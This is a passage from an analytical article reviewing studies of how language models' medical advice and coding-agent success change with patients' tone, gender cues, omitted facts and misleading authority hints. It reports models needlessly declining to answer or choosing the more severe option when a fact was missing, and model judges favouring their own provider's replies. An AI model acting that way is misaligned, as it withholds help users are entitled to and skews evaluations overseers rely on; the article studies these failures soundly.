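- **VISIT:** should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
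- **RESOURCE:** should the patient get a test, a scan, a referral or something similar?

Llama-3-8B wrote some of the alterations, was one of the models tested, and recorded all the models' answers, although the researchers say they checked the recorded answers by hand. They identified wrong decisions by comparing the models' answers with clinicians' responses, which they had for 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

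### What the "7 to 9 percent" counts

A model's advice on the same message can vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each message three times, measured this variation on the original messages, and subtracted it. For example, if 15% of answers differed between two runs of the original and 22% differed between the original and an altered version, they would report 7. The reported figures are therefore percentage points, though they are labelled "%" in the paper.

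These are the results for self-management, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages:

| Alteration | Answers that changed | Changed to self-management | Wrongly changed to self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
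| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Average, as published | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's response, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. The published averages don't match the means of the rows above them, which are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

The first column counts self-management answers that changed in either direction. Gourabathina and colleagues summarise it as an average rise of about 7 to 9% in shifts of self-management advice. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported this as a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", but the published average for changes towards self-management is 4.6 points, and 4.1 for wrong ones.

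Even 4.6 points is not a net rise, because other answers moved the opposite way. If the first two columns are both shares of all answers, as the definitions suggest, subtracting one from the other gives the changes away from self-management. For colourful wording that is 12.9 − 6.5 = 6.4 points, almost equal to the 6.5 points in the other direction. Lower case would produce a net rise of about 4 points and typing errors a net fall of about 5. Over all nine alterations, the changes in the two directions roughly balance.

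Recommendations to see a clinician fell. Changes from "visit" to "no visit" rose by more than the total number of changes did, so changes in the opposite direction must have become rarer. These figures imply a net fall of about 4 points.

The researchers also report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. But the errors don't cancel out for patients, because someone whom a model wrongly tells to stay at home gains nothing when another patient gets an unnecessary appointment.

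Colourful wording caused the most changes on all three questions, including 5.4 points for visits and 6.9 for tests and referrals. But in the table for a second run, at a setting that makes the models' answers nearly deterministic, gender swapping has the highest values and colourful wording is in the middle. That table is hard to interpret because it lists 24% as the baseline, while the text describes the baseline as zero and 24% as the average effect of the alterations.

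### Differences between women and men

Advice about visits changed more often for female patients than for male patients under most alterations, and the models more often wrongly dropped a recommendation to see a clinician when the patient was a woman. Advice about self-management changed more for men, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to stay at home. The main figure is about 7% more errors for women after the program added spaces, which is probably also in percentage points because it compares the error rates of two groups. The printed example of this alteration also has "male" inserted into a woman's message.

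The researchers then removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The advice still differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the gender a model infers is key to understanding its biases.

The model could also be guessing the gender from how serious the case sounds. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it took for women, which would also happen if it assumed that the urgent cases were men. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to compare messages that differ only in the stated gender. The gender-swapped versions differ only in this way, and they did change the advice.

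### The conversational test

For the 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, the task was to name the disease. The researchers presented each case in four forms: the original description, a conversation in which a doctor model asked a simulated patient one question, a longer conversation, and a summary of the longer conversation. They left out the uncertain and colourful alterations because clinicians had written the cases, so there was no patient's style to change. They therefore did not test these cases with the alteration that had the largest effect on patients' messages.

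Averaged over the other seven alterations, accuracy fell by these amounts, again apparently in percentage points:

| Format | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Case description | 7.5 |
| One question | 6.9 |
| Several questions | 7.6 |
| Summary of the conversation | 7.2 |

By these figures, accuracy fell about as much without conversation as with it, although Gourabathina and colleagues say that conversation amplifies the problem. Overall accuracy held steady on the patients' messages, which may be because a yes-or-no decision about a visit leaves less room for error than naming one disease out of many.

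### Models compared with medical students

A change in a model's advice is easier to judge if people read the same messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 50 OncQA cases and 50 Reddit posts, each in five versions: original, gender-swapped, gender-removed, uncertain and colourful. It added 100 exam and dermatology cases, each as a description, a simulated conversation and a summary of that conversation, for a total of 800 texts. Each text came with three questions, which made 2,400 decisions. Four models made each decision three times, giving 28,800 model answers, and three people made each one, giving 7,200 human answers.

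The people were 36 US medical students, although the paper often calls them clinicians or experts. About two-thirds were in their third or fourth year. No student saw two versions of the same case. They agreed with one another only modestly, scoring about 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The students recommended self-management more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points on average. For the cancer patients, all models except Palmyra-Med almost never recommended it, and all of them almost always recommended a test or referral.

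This result is compatible with *The Medium is the Message*, in which altered wording sometimes moved models towards self-management. That study compared each model with its own earlier answers, while MedPerturb compares models with people. A model could raise its rate of self-management advice from 5% to 10% after a change of wording and still be far below a student's 45%. Models also had to answer yes or no in MedPerturb, whereas in the earlier study they wrote free advice for another model to classify. They may be more likely to give a cautious "no" when they can't add conditions.

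### How MedPerturb measures stability

To compare how steady models and students were, the researchers used mutual information. It measures how much the answer to the original message tells you about the answer to the altered one:

**MI = sum over all pairs (a, b) of P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]**

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and P is the share of messages with that answer or pair of answers. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Take four invented readers who each judge 100 messages in both versions:

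| Reader | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Answers changed | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.28 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.14 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Reader A never changes an answer and gets the maximum score of 1 bit. Reader B changes 20 answers, so the original answer predicts the second less reliably, and the score drops to 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits.

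Readers C and D never change an answer, but both score lower than B, which shows the weakness of the measure. C nearly always says no and D always does, so knowing the first answer helps you little or not at all in guessing the second.

The students had significantly higher mutual information than the models on nearly every question and alteration, and MedPerturb concludes that gender and style influence models more than people. But the models resembled reader C, rarely saying yes to self-management or no to tests. The students' answers were more mixed, so they could score higher even if their answers changed more often. But different students read the two versions of each case, so ordinary disagreement between people lowers their score. Because these distortions work in opposite directions, mutual information alone can't show which group was steadier.

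For the conversations and summaries, MedPerturb uses a simpler measure, the share of answers that changed. This share was about 20 percentage points higher for the students than for the models. Students recommended self-management more often and tests less often when they read a summary instead of the original description. The researchers suggest that the summaries may obscure or omit clinical details.

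### Whether the feeling is extraneous

All these comparisons assume that the altered wording should make no difference. That is reasonable for capitals or stray spaces, but less so for fear or doubt. One of the Reddit posts comes from a 21-year-old woman who lost consciousness and had convulsions. She writes that when she came round she felt intense anxiety and cried for no reason, which had never happened when she merely fainted. This emotion is part of her medical history. Later in the post she says that her parents don't take her seriously, which is much less useful to a doctor trying to understand the seizure. An evaluator who deleted all the emotion from her post would remove part of her medical history along with the remark about her parents.

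Strong wording can also be a patient's only way to say how bad a symptom is, and hesitant wording may mean the patient isn't sure what happened. A doctor who can't examine the patient might sensibly take either into account.

MedPerturb's alterations changed the content of the messages as well as their tone. Llama-3-8B's colourful and uncertain rewrites were 45 to 62% longer than the originals, compared with 4 to 15% for the same two kinds of rewriting in *The Medium is the Message*. In one original, a woman on chemotherapy feels lightheaded, says she almost passed out when she got up, and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she is also "seriously worried" about her health and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she only thinks she might have almost passed out. She also suggests low blood pressure as a cause, wonders whether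 to drink some water, and says it could be nothing.

The majority of students agreed with the majority of models about self-management in 38% of the original cancer cases and 94% of the colourful versions. The models were already close to never recommending self-management, so most of the rise in agreement probably came from the students' answers. If the models' majority answer was "no" in every case, the students' majority recommended self-management in 31 of the 50 original cases and 3 of the 50 colourful versions. On the Reddit posts, agreement rose from 54% to 84%.

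MIT News reported that follow-up work found such changes had no effect on human clinicians' accuracy. MedPerturb doesn't measure accuracy, but a shift this large suggests that colourful wording did influence the students. If the wording changed what a careful reader ought to advise, a model that changed its advice was not making a mistake. The evaluator would then need a new answer key, as with the missing departure time.

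### Experienced physicians and somewhat newer models

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these problems. It replaced the students with ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o rewrote the messages under stricter instructions, which allowed at most one or two intensifying words per sentence and no change to the question. Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority decision became the answer key. The models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B.

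On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the key 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. With colourful wording, GPT-4o's score fell by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. But the physicians also scored lower on the colourful messages. For tests and referrals, they matched the key 84.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% on the originals.

Neither of those physician figures cleanly measures the effect of tone. The originals included the exam and dermatology cases, which had no colourful versions, so the two sets of cases differed. The physicians who judged an original had also helped set its answer key, which raised their score on the originals.

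To check whether the rewriting had changed the medical question, the researchers repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions. These are the average changes over the two gender and two tone alterations:

| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
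| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' decisions were expected to stay steady, because the researchers chose cases where most physicians saw no reason to change them. The models' losses on these cases are more informative. Every model became less accurate, though three of the five lost less than 4 points. MedGemma lost the least but started with the lowest accuracy, 74.2%. *Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent. Both might call for a visit, but one patient might need to be seen tonight and the other next week.

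*The Medium is the Message* emphasised patients who lost care they needed, but most of these models erred in the other direction. They recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. Qwen was an exception, since some alterations made it more likely to give harmful advice about managing at home. Evaluators therefore can't assume that emotional or untidy wording will shift every model's errors in the same direction.

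All of these medical results come from superseded models. *The Medium is the Message* and MedPerturb used GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3. *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026, but all five of its models are from earlier years. Newer and larger models often handled misspellings better in other tasks, so current models may also give steadier medical advice, but these studies can't show whether they do.

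### Rude and polite questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the dispute about what counts as evidence, because the right option is the same whether the user is polite or insulting. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude, neutral and very polite prompts on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. In 27 of 36 comparisons, accuracy was lower with the very rude prompt than with the neutral or very polite one. This is weaker evidence than 27 independent results would be, because the same rude score can count twice, once against each of the other tones.

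The differences were also small. On questions about professional law, Llama scored 1.93 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. GPT and Llama did worse on philosophy questions when the prompt was very rude. The prompt's tone had no statistically significant effect on Gemini's scores on any task.

*Mind Your Tone* (2025) found the opposite, with higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions when prompts were rude. The results for rudeness now include a loss, a gain and a null result, so there is no good reason to expect it to move scores in the same direction across models.

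Both studies varied politeness towards the model, which is different from fear or urgency about the user's own situation. An evaluator could test distress in the same way by adding a mention of the mother in hospital to the rail-ticket question and keeping the departure time.

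## Medical questions with details left out

Patients leave details out of their messages, often because they don't know what a doctor would need. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes a user who asked how to lower a lab value and only later said that a clinician had called it genetic.

### Taking facts out of exam questions

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, removed details on purpose from two sets of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedQA is the larger set, and Medbullets has more complex cases. The researchers dropped the MedQA questions on basic science, which left 1,046. GPT-4o then rewrote each question without one category of information at a time. This is how the losses in accuracy ranked, averaged over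 the models:

| Category removed | Examples | Loss on MedQA | Loss on Medbullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination findings | What the doctor saw or felt | Largest, with test results | Third |
| Test results | Blood work, scans | Largest, with examination findings | Fourth |
| History of the complaint | Symptoms, onset, duration | Middle | Largest |
| Past history | Earlier illnesses, family history | Middle | Fifth |
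| Demographics | Age, sex, occupation | Smallest, with other details | Second |
| Other details | Who came with the patient | Smallest, with demographics | Smallest |

The study ranks the losses in accuracy in its text but shows their size only in charts. The five proprietary models (GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 and two of Gemini 1.5) scored higher than the three open models with 8 billion parameters, but they lost more when examination findings or test results were missing. That doesn't necessarily make the proprietary models more fragile, because a model that often guesses has less accuracy to lose.

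The models differed somewhat. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the most without test results, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash depended more on the patient's history. GPT-4o was fairly stable overall but dropped sharply on Medbullets treatment questions without the history. On the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without the "other" details, and Gemini did better without demographics. These gains come from one subject area in the smaller set, so a few questions could account for them.

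The MedQA ranking is of limited use for a public chatbot because people at home rarely have examination findings to report. They do know when their symptoms began, and leaving out that kind of history lowered accuracy the most on Medbullets. *MedClarify* (2026) removed six similar categories of information from published cases and exam questions, which also lowered diagnostic accuracy.

### Deleted words compared with misspelt words

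*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared deletion with misspelling on three tasks of 1,000 test items each: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. The researchers tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, a smaller medical model, on the first two.

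A program added typing errors, replaced words with homophones ("disease" with "decease") or deleted words, each at three levels. Counting every combination of model, task and level once gives 24 results for each alteration:

| Alteration | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
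| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion lowered the score by at least 5% in 16 of the 24 results, compared with 9 for typing errors and 7 for homophones. The study's headline figure is that performance improved in 38 of 270 cases, but this counts most results three or four times, once for each performance measure. In the table above, scores rose in 5 of 72 results.

The levels don't match exactly, because typing errors affected 10, 30 or 50% of characters, deletion removed the same percentages of words, and homophones replaced at most 30% of words. Still, errors in half the characters are far more damage than a patient's typing would do, and even that never cut a score by more than half. A misspelt word leaves some evidence of what it was. A model can recover a deleted word only from context, which is enough to restore "life" in "quality of life" but not the name of a drug.

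The program chose words by part of speech, without regard to their clinical importance, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when a patient omits one decisive symptom. Most of the largest drops in performance also occurred on the tweets, which are not really a medical task.

Some of the gains may reflect problems with the answer key. The key labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease", so a model that classified it as a neoplasm, or tumour, was marked wrong, although both labels fit. When the program altered words such as "cancer", the model gave the expected label and gained the mark.

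### One question with one fact missing

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses medical scoring systems to establish exactly when a missing fact matters. One is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

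When facts are missing, work out the lowest and highest totals the patient could have. The available facts settle the answer if

**lowest possible total ≥ threshold, or highest possible total < threshold**

Take an invented patient who is 80 and has heart failure, but no high blood pressure, diabetes or earlier stroke. Her total is 2, so she is at high risk. Now remove one fact at a time from the full description:

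| Fact removed | Possible totals | Is she at high risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Blood pressure | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Earlier stroke | 2 or 4 | Yes |
| Age | 1 or 2 | Depends on her age |
| Heart failure | 1 or 2 | Depends on whether she has it |

In the first three rows, the original answer is still the best one, and a model that refuses to answer is too cautious. If her age is missing, the model should ask for it, since she can reply in a few seconds.

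It is harder to find out whether the patient has heart failure if she has never been diagnosed and would need a heart scan. A doctor could reasonably wait for the scan, explain what each result would mean, or treat her as high-risk in the meantime. An answer key with one correct option can't represent all of these responses.

An evaluator can't label a missing fact as essential without saying what the user wants to know. If the user asks for the patient's exact score instead of her risk group, not knowing whether she has diabetes leaves two possible answers.

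### Giving credit for a good question

In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the models had to choose one of the listed options, and the original answer still counted as correct whatever GPT-4o had removed. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore reasonable, because the models had less evidence. If the remaining facts fit two diseases equally well, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time.

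As with the missing departure time, a model graded against the original answer key scores better by guessing than by asking for the missing details. Let *p* be the probability that the original answer is right, given the facts that remain. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, guessing that answer earns *p* on average, while asking earns 0.

An evaluator can correct this by answering the model's question, marking its next reply, and deducting a small cost *c* for having asked. Suppose the model uses the new fact correctly. Then:

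- answering at once earns *p*
- asking for the deciding fact earns 1 − *c*
- asking for a fact that doesn't help earns *p* − *c*

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking for the deciding fact is better whenever *p* is below 0.9. For the patient whose diabetes status is missing, *p* is 1, so asking would lower the score by 0.1. The penalty can be higher when answering the question would require a scan or a blood test. A reply that covers both possibilities ("high risk if you are 75 or over, otherwise not") should get full marks without a second turn if both halves are right.

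ClinDet-Bench uses a simpler rule, offering the options "met", "not met" and "unable to determine", each of which is correct for some cases. This rewards justified uncertainty but doesn't test whether the model can identify what to ask.

### Whether models notice what is missing

ClinDet-Bench contains 94 cases based on 16 scoring systems. The researchers tested each model only on systems it had explained correctly, so that mistakes would not simply reflect missing knowledge. With complete information, the eight models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows what happened with incomplete information, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged "unable to determine" in case of doubt:

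| Model | Answer settled, plain | Answer settled, cautious | Answer open, plain | Answer open, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
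| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

A physician reviewed 125 errors made with step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had answered prematurely by assuming a plausible value for a missing fact. In another 18, it treated the fact's absence as decisive and either declined to answer or chose the more severe conclusion as a precaution.

In Watanabe and colleagues' table, the cautious prompt helped all eight models on the open cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the settled ones. These results don't fully support their conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless refusals. Each percentage is also based on about 30 cases at most, so small changes are weak evidence.

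The same group then tested what makes a case look complete. In *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), a model is given two cases with missing facts and must pick the one that still contains enough information to determine the answer. Over 120 pairs, five models chose wrongly 34 to 43% of the time without extended reasoning and 2 to 20% of the time with it. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

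The researchers then added one relevant fact to the unsettled case without settling it. GPT-5.5's error rate without reasoning rose from 34% to 53%. At its highest reasoning setting, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, a difference of four pairs. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate still rose from 12.5% to 23.3% at its highest setting. With reasoning off, adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead made a case look less complete. A patient who gives many relevant details but omits the deciding one may therefore be more likely to get a premature answer than one who writes very little.

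These tests measure whether models recognise a gap in the user's information, which is easier to mark than a conversation. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. The four models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also served as the judges.

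On a sample of 50 replies, the model judges approved 66 to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The judges also tended to favour models from their own provider, enough to change which model seemed safest. But the two clinicians' approval rates differed by 18 points, so the criterion leaves much to judgement.

Cutting a message in half also does not always remove a fact needed to answer it. The sample came from 33 shortened messages, and 14 of them were still answerable. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, where asking about symptoms would make no sense. Afrasyab, who works for a company, did this audit alone and also rated replies. When he restricted the analysis to clinical questions he judged incomplete, the gap between the model judges and the human consensus grew from 21 to 29 points.

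A model's follow-up questions also have to improve its final answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in tests on MediQ, an earlier benchmark, telling models to ask follow-up questions lowered their diagnostic accuracy. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) scores the questions themselves, using HealthBench conversations in which each follow-up question is rated for diagnostic importance.

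*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) compares asking follow-up questions with rephrasing the same incomplete query, on 1,034 symptom queries and 487 questions about whether a food is safe. Without the rephrasing control, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a gain came from the new facts or just from tidier wording.

### Wrong opinions, stated tentatively or firmly

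Users may also fill a gap with a mistaken belief. In their second experiment, Lim and colleagues added a wrong opinion to the exam questions. They describe this opinion as misinformation from users, but the prompt attributed it to other physicians. In the firm version, the physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer, and in the tentative version, they thought the answer "might not be" that option. The prompt also described the physicians as novices or experts, and the model as a medical assistant or a medical expert.

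Firm wording did the most harm, followed by attribution to experts. The title given to the model mattered less, though calling it an "expert" made proprietary models somewhat more resistant. GPT-4o was the most affected, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and within the Claude and Gemini families the stronger model was swayed more often. The harm was greater on Medbullets than on MedQA.

The finding about tone is uncertain because the study's supplement prints the wordings under the opposite labels, with "ruled out" as tentative and "might not be" as firm. One of the "expert" prompts also says "novice". The finding holds if these errors are only in the supplement, but if the labels were also swapped in the analysis, tentative opinions did more harm than firm ones.

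The prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly". A model would therefore lose marks for following this instruction as well as for misplaced trust, which may be why the stronger models did worse.

Some open models even improved. In one printed example, a man with schizophrenia has a milky discharge from his nipples, and the task is to choose which of five drugs is *not* likely to be the cause. The prompt includes a claim that experts ruled out bromocriptine, the correct answer. Since the task is to rule out a drug as the cause, this supposedly misleading hint points to the right option. More generally, according to a trade article on the published study, *how user framing affects medical ai reliability*, merely naming an option made some models more likely to choose it, and the gains disappeared when the researchers changed the prompts to prevent this.

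Other work supports the finding that authority sways models. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models with similar hints. Suitable amounts of extra reasoning made the models more robust, but they still readily abandoned correct reasoning when the hint came from an expert physician. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) describes a test of 20 models at Mount Sinai in New York, where models trusted false claims from doctors more than those from social media.

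The pattern across models may differ when the mistaken belief is the patient's own. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients with biased beliefs and found large losses in diagnostic accuracy across six models, with the largest losses in the weaker models. Lim and colleagues found the reverse pattern, which could be because they instructed models to answer "accordingly". An evaluator could check by running the same questions without that instruction.

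## Short requests to coding agents

Developers also leave facts out of their requests, but a coding agent, which is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, can find some of them without asking. If a developer writes only that a program crashes, the agent can run the program, read the error message and search the code for the cause.

Researchers often test coding agents on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. Each task starts from an issue, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The agent receives the issue and the project's code, and resolves the task if its changes pass tests it can't see. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder ones from larger projects.

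### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected recordings of developers working with agents such as Claude Code. The developers had installed a logging tool and published the logs along with their code. *RealSWE* took the first request of each session in an early version of this collection and kept 718 that people had typed themselves and that asked for a bug fix or a new feature. It compared these with 1,229 tasks from the two benchmarks.

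GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of every request into categories based on GitHub's standard issue forms. Nearly all requests stated the problem or the wanted feature. The other categories were much rarer in real requests:

| Kind of request | Information | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour (what should happen instead) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
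| Bug fix | Environment (operating system, versions) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information (links, dates and so on) | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature | Motivation (why the user wants it) | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

In 88% of real requests, the user gave either the problem alone or the problem with additional information. The same was true of 7% of benchmark tasks.

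The real requests contain fewer kinds of information, but they aren't always short. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks. Error messages count as part of the problem, so a user who pastes in a long one and types "fix this" has given only the problem.

The 88% also describes what people typed, which is not always what the agents received. Of 1,589 first requests to fix or create something, the researchers removed 542, about a third, because a language model had written them. Most of these were plans that Claude Code had drafted and then received as its next instruction. An agent that starts from such a plan may have far more detail than the user typed.

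The developers were also an unusual group. The first release of the dataset covered only 205 public projects, and Baumann and colleagues warn that early adopters of a new tool may not represent other users. The dataset contains no company code. In the latest version, about 16% of sessions come from the logging tool's own project.

### Building matched versions of a task

To measure the effect of sparse requests, the *RealSWE* researchers rebuilt benchmark tasks in versions that share the same code and hidden tests. GPT-5.4 did the work in three steps:

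1. It labelled each task as a bug fix or a feature request and removed headings left over from GitHub's forms.
2. It assigned every line of the original text to one of the categories, without rewriting anything.
3. It rewrote each category in the most common style of real requests, which is casual, confident and phrased as a command. It had to leave code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

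The researchers could then combine the categories in any way. This required an original that contained every category, which 302 tasks had. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment, so the researchers added it to the originals from the machine setup used for testing. A model judge checked these 403 tasks and rejected 22, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

For the main test, the researchers used one sparse version of each of the 381 tasks. The agent received only the problem in 278 tasks, and the problem plus the additional information in the other 103. One complete request was "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

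The model that rewrote the tasks might have dropped facts, as the models that paraphrased hospital notes did. Two people checked 100 rewritten tasks and found a minor loss of information in one and a slight change of meaning in another. Neither affected what the agent had to do. The model judge missed the loss of information and flagged a different task, so the human check is better evidence.

### How much the scores fell

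All seven models resolved fewer tasks with the sparse requests. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Original | Sparse | Change, all tasks | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
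| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average fall was 6.4 percentage points (9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests). The agents hardly searched more to make up for the missing facts. Six of the seven took more steps, but the average increase was only 1.8%.

The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the other four models kept their places. The evidence for this change is weaker than for the overall fall. In the table, MiMo V2.5 Pro went from 1.0 point behind Qwen to 0.5 points ahead, a shift of 1.5 points. The researchers report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points, but for that test they counted a task as resolved only if the model succeeded in at least two of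 its three runs. Seven models also make 21 pairs, and if the researchers chose this pair after seeing the scores, a result this strong could easily be due to chance.

The researchers note that they did not test the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A stronger model might infer more from the code. But among the seven models tested, the better ones were not less affected. Every model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, lost about 15%.

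### Wording or missing facts

The sparse requests differ from the originals in both wording and content. To separate the two, the researchers gave four of the models a casual version with all the facts and then removed one category at a time. Averaging their results over the four models gives:

| Task | Version of the request | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Original | 56.2% |
| Bug fix | All facts, casual wording | 56.2% |
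| Bug fix | Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Bug fix | Environment also removed | 55.2% |
| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce also removed | 54.4% |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% |
| Feature | Original | 44.2% |
| Feature | All facts, casual wording | 42.4% |
| Feature | Additional information removed | 43.0% |
| Feature | Motivation also removed | 39.6% |

Casual wording made no difference to bug fixes on average. The researchers compared it with the original wording eight times, once for each combination of model and type of task, and found no statistically significant differences. They conclude that wording has no systematic effect.

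That conclusion is less secure for feature requests. Casual wording lowered scores on them by 1.8 points on average, and the same four models lost about 4.5 points on feature requests in the main test, so wording could account for about 40% of that loss. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of wording on feature requests runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6, which is too wide to rule out a meaningful effect. GPT-5.4's instructions also didn't mention spelling mistakes or unfinished sentences, so the experiment tests only tidy casual English.

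For bug fixes, the desired behaviour was the only category whose removal clearly lowered the score. The loss averaged 8.0 points and was significant for all four models. The researchers had removed the categories in a fixed order, so they also tried adding the desired behaviour to five different combinations of facts on the two DeepSeek models. This raised the score every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

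The effect of motivation is less certain. Removing the motivation lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points, but lowered the other three models' scores by only 1.8 to 2.8. The statistical evidence for an average effect is also mixed, since the confidence interval just excludes zero but the significance test gives a p-value of 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The 9.1-point fall on bug fixes was measured on tasks that all originally stated the desired behaviour. In the two benchmarks as a whole, 73.5% of bug reports state it, compared with 5.4% of real requests. By the weighted-score formula, this difference would make a benchmark score for bug fixes too high by about 0.681 × 8.0 = 5.4 points, assuming that stating the desired behaviour matters as much in the tasks the researchers left out.

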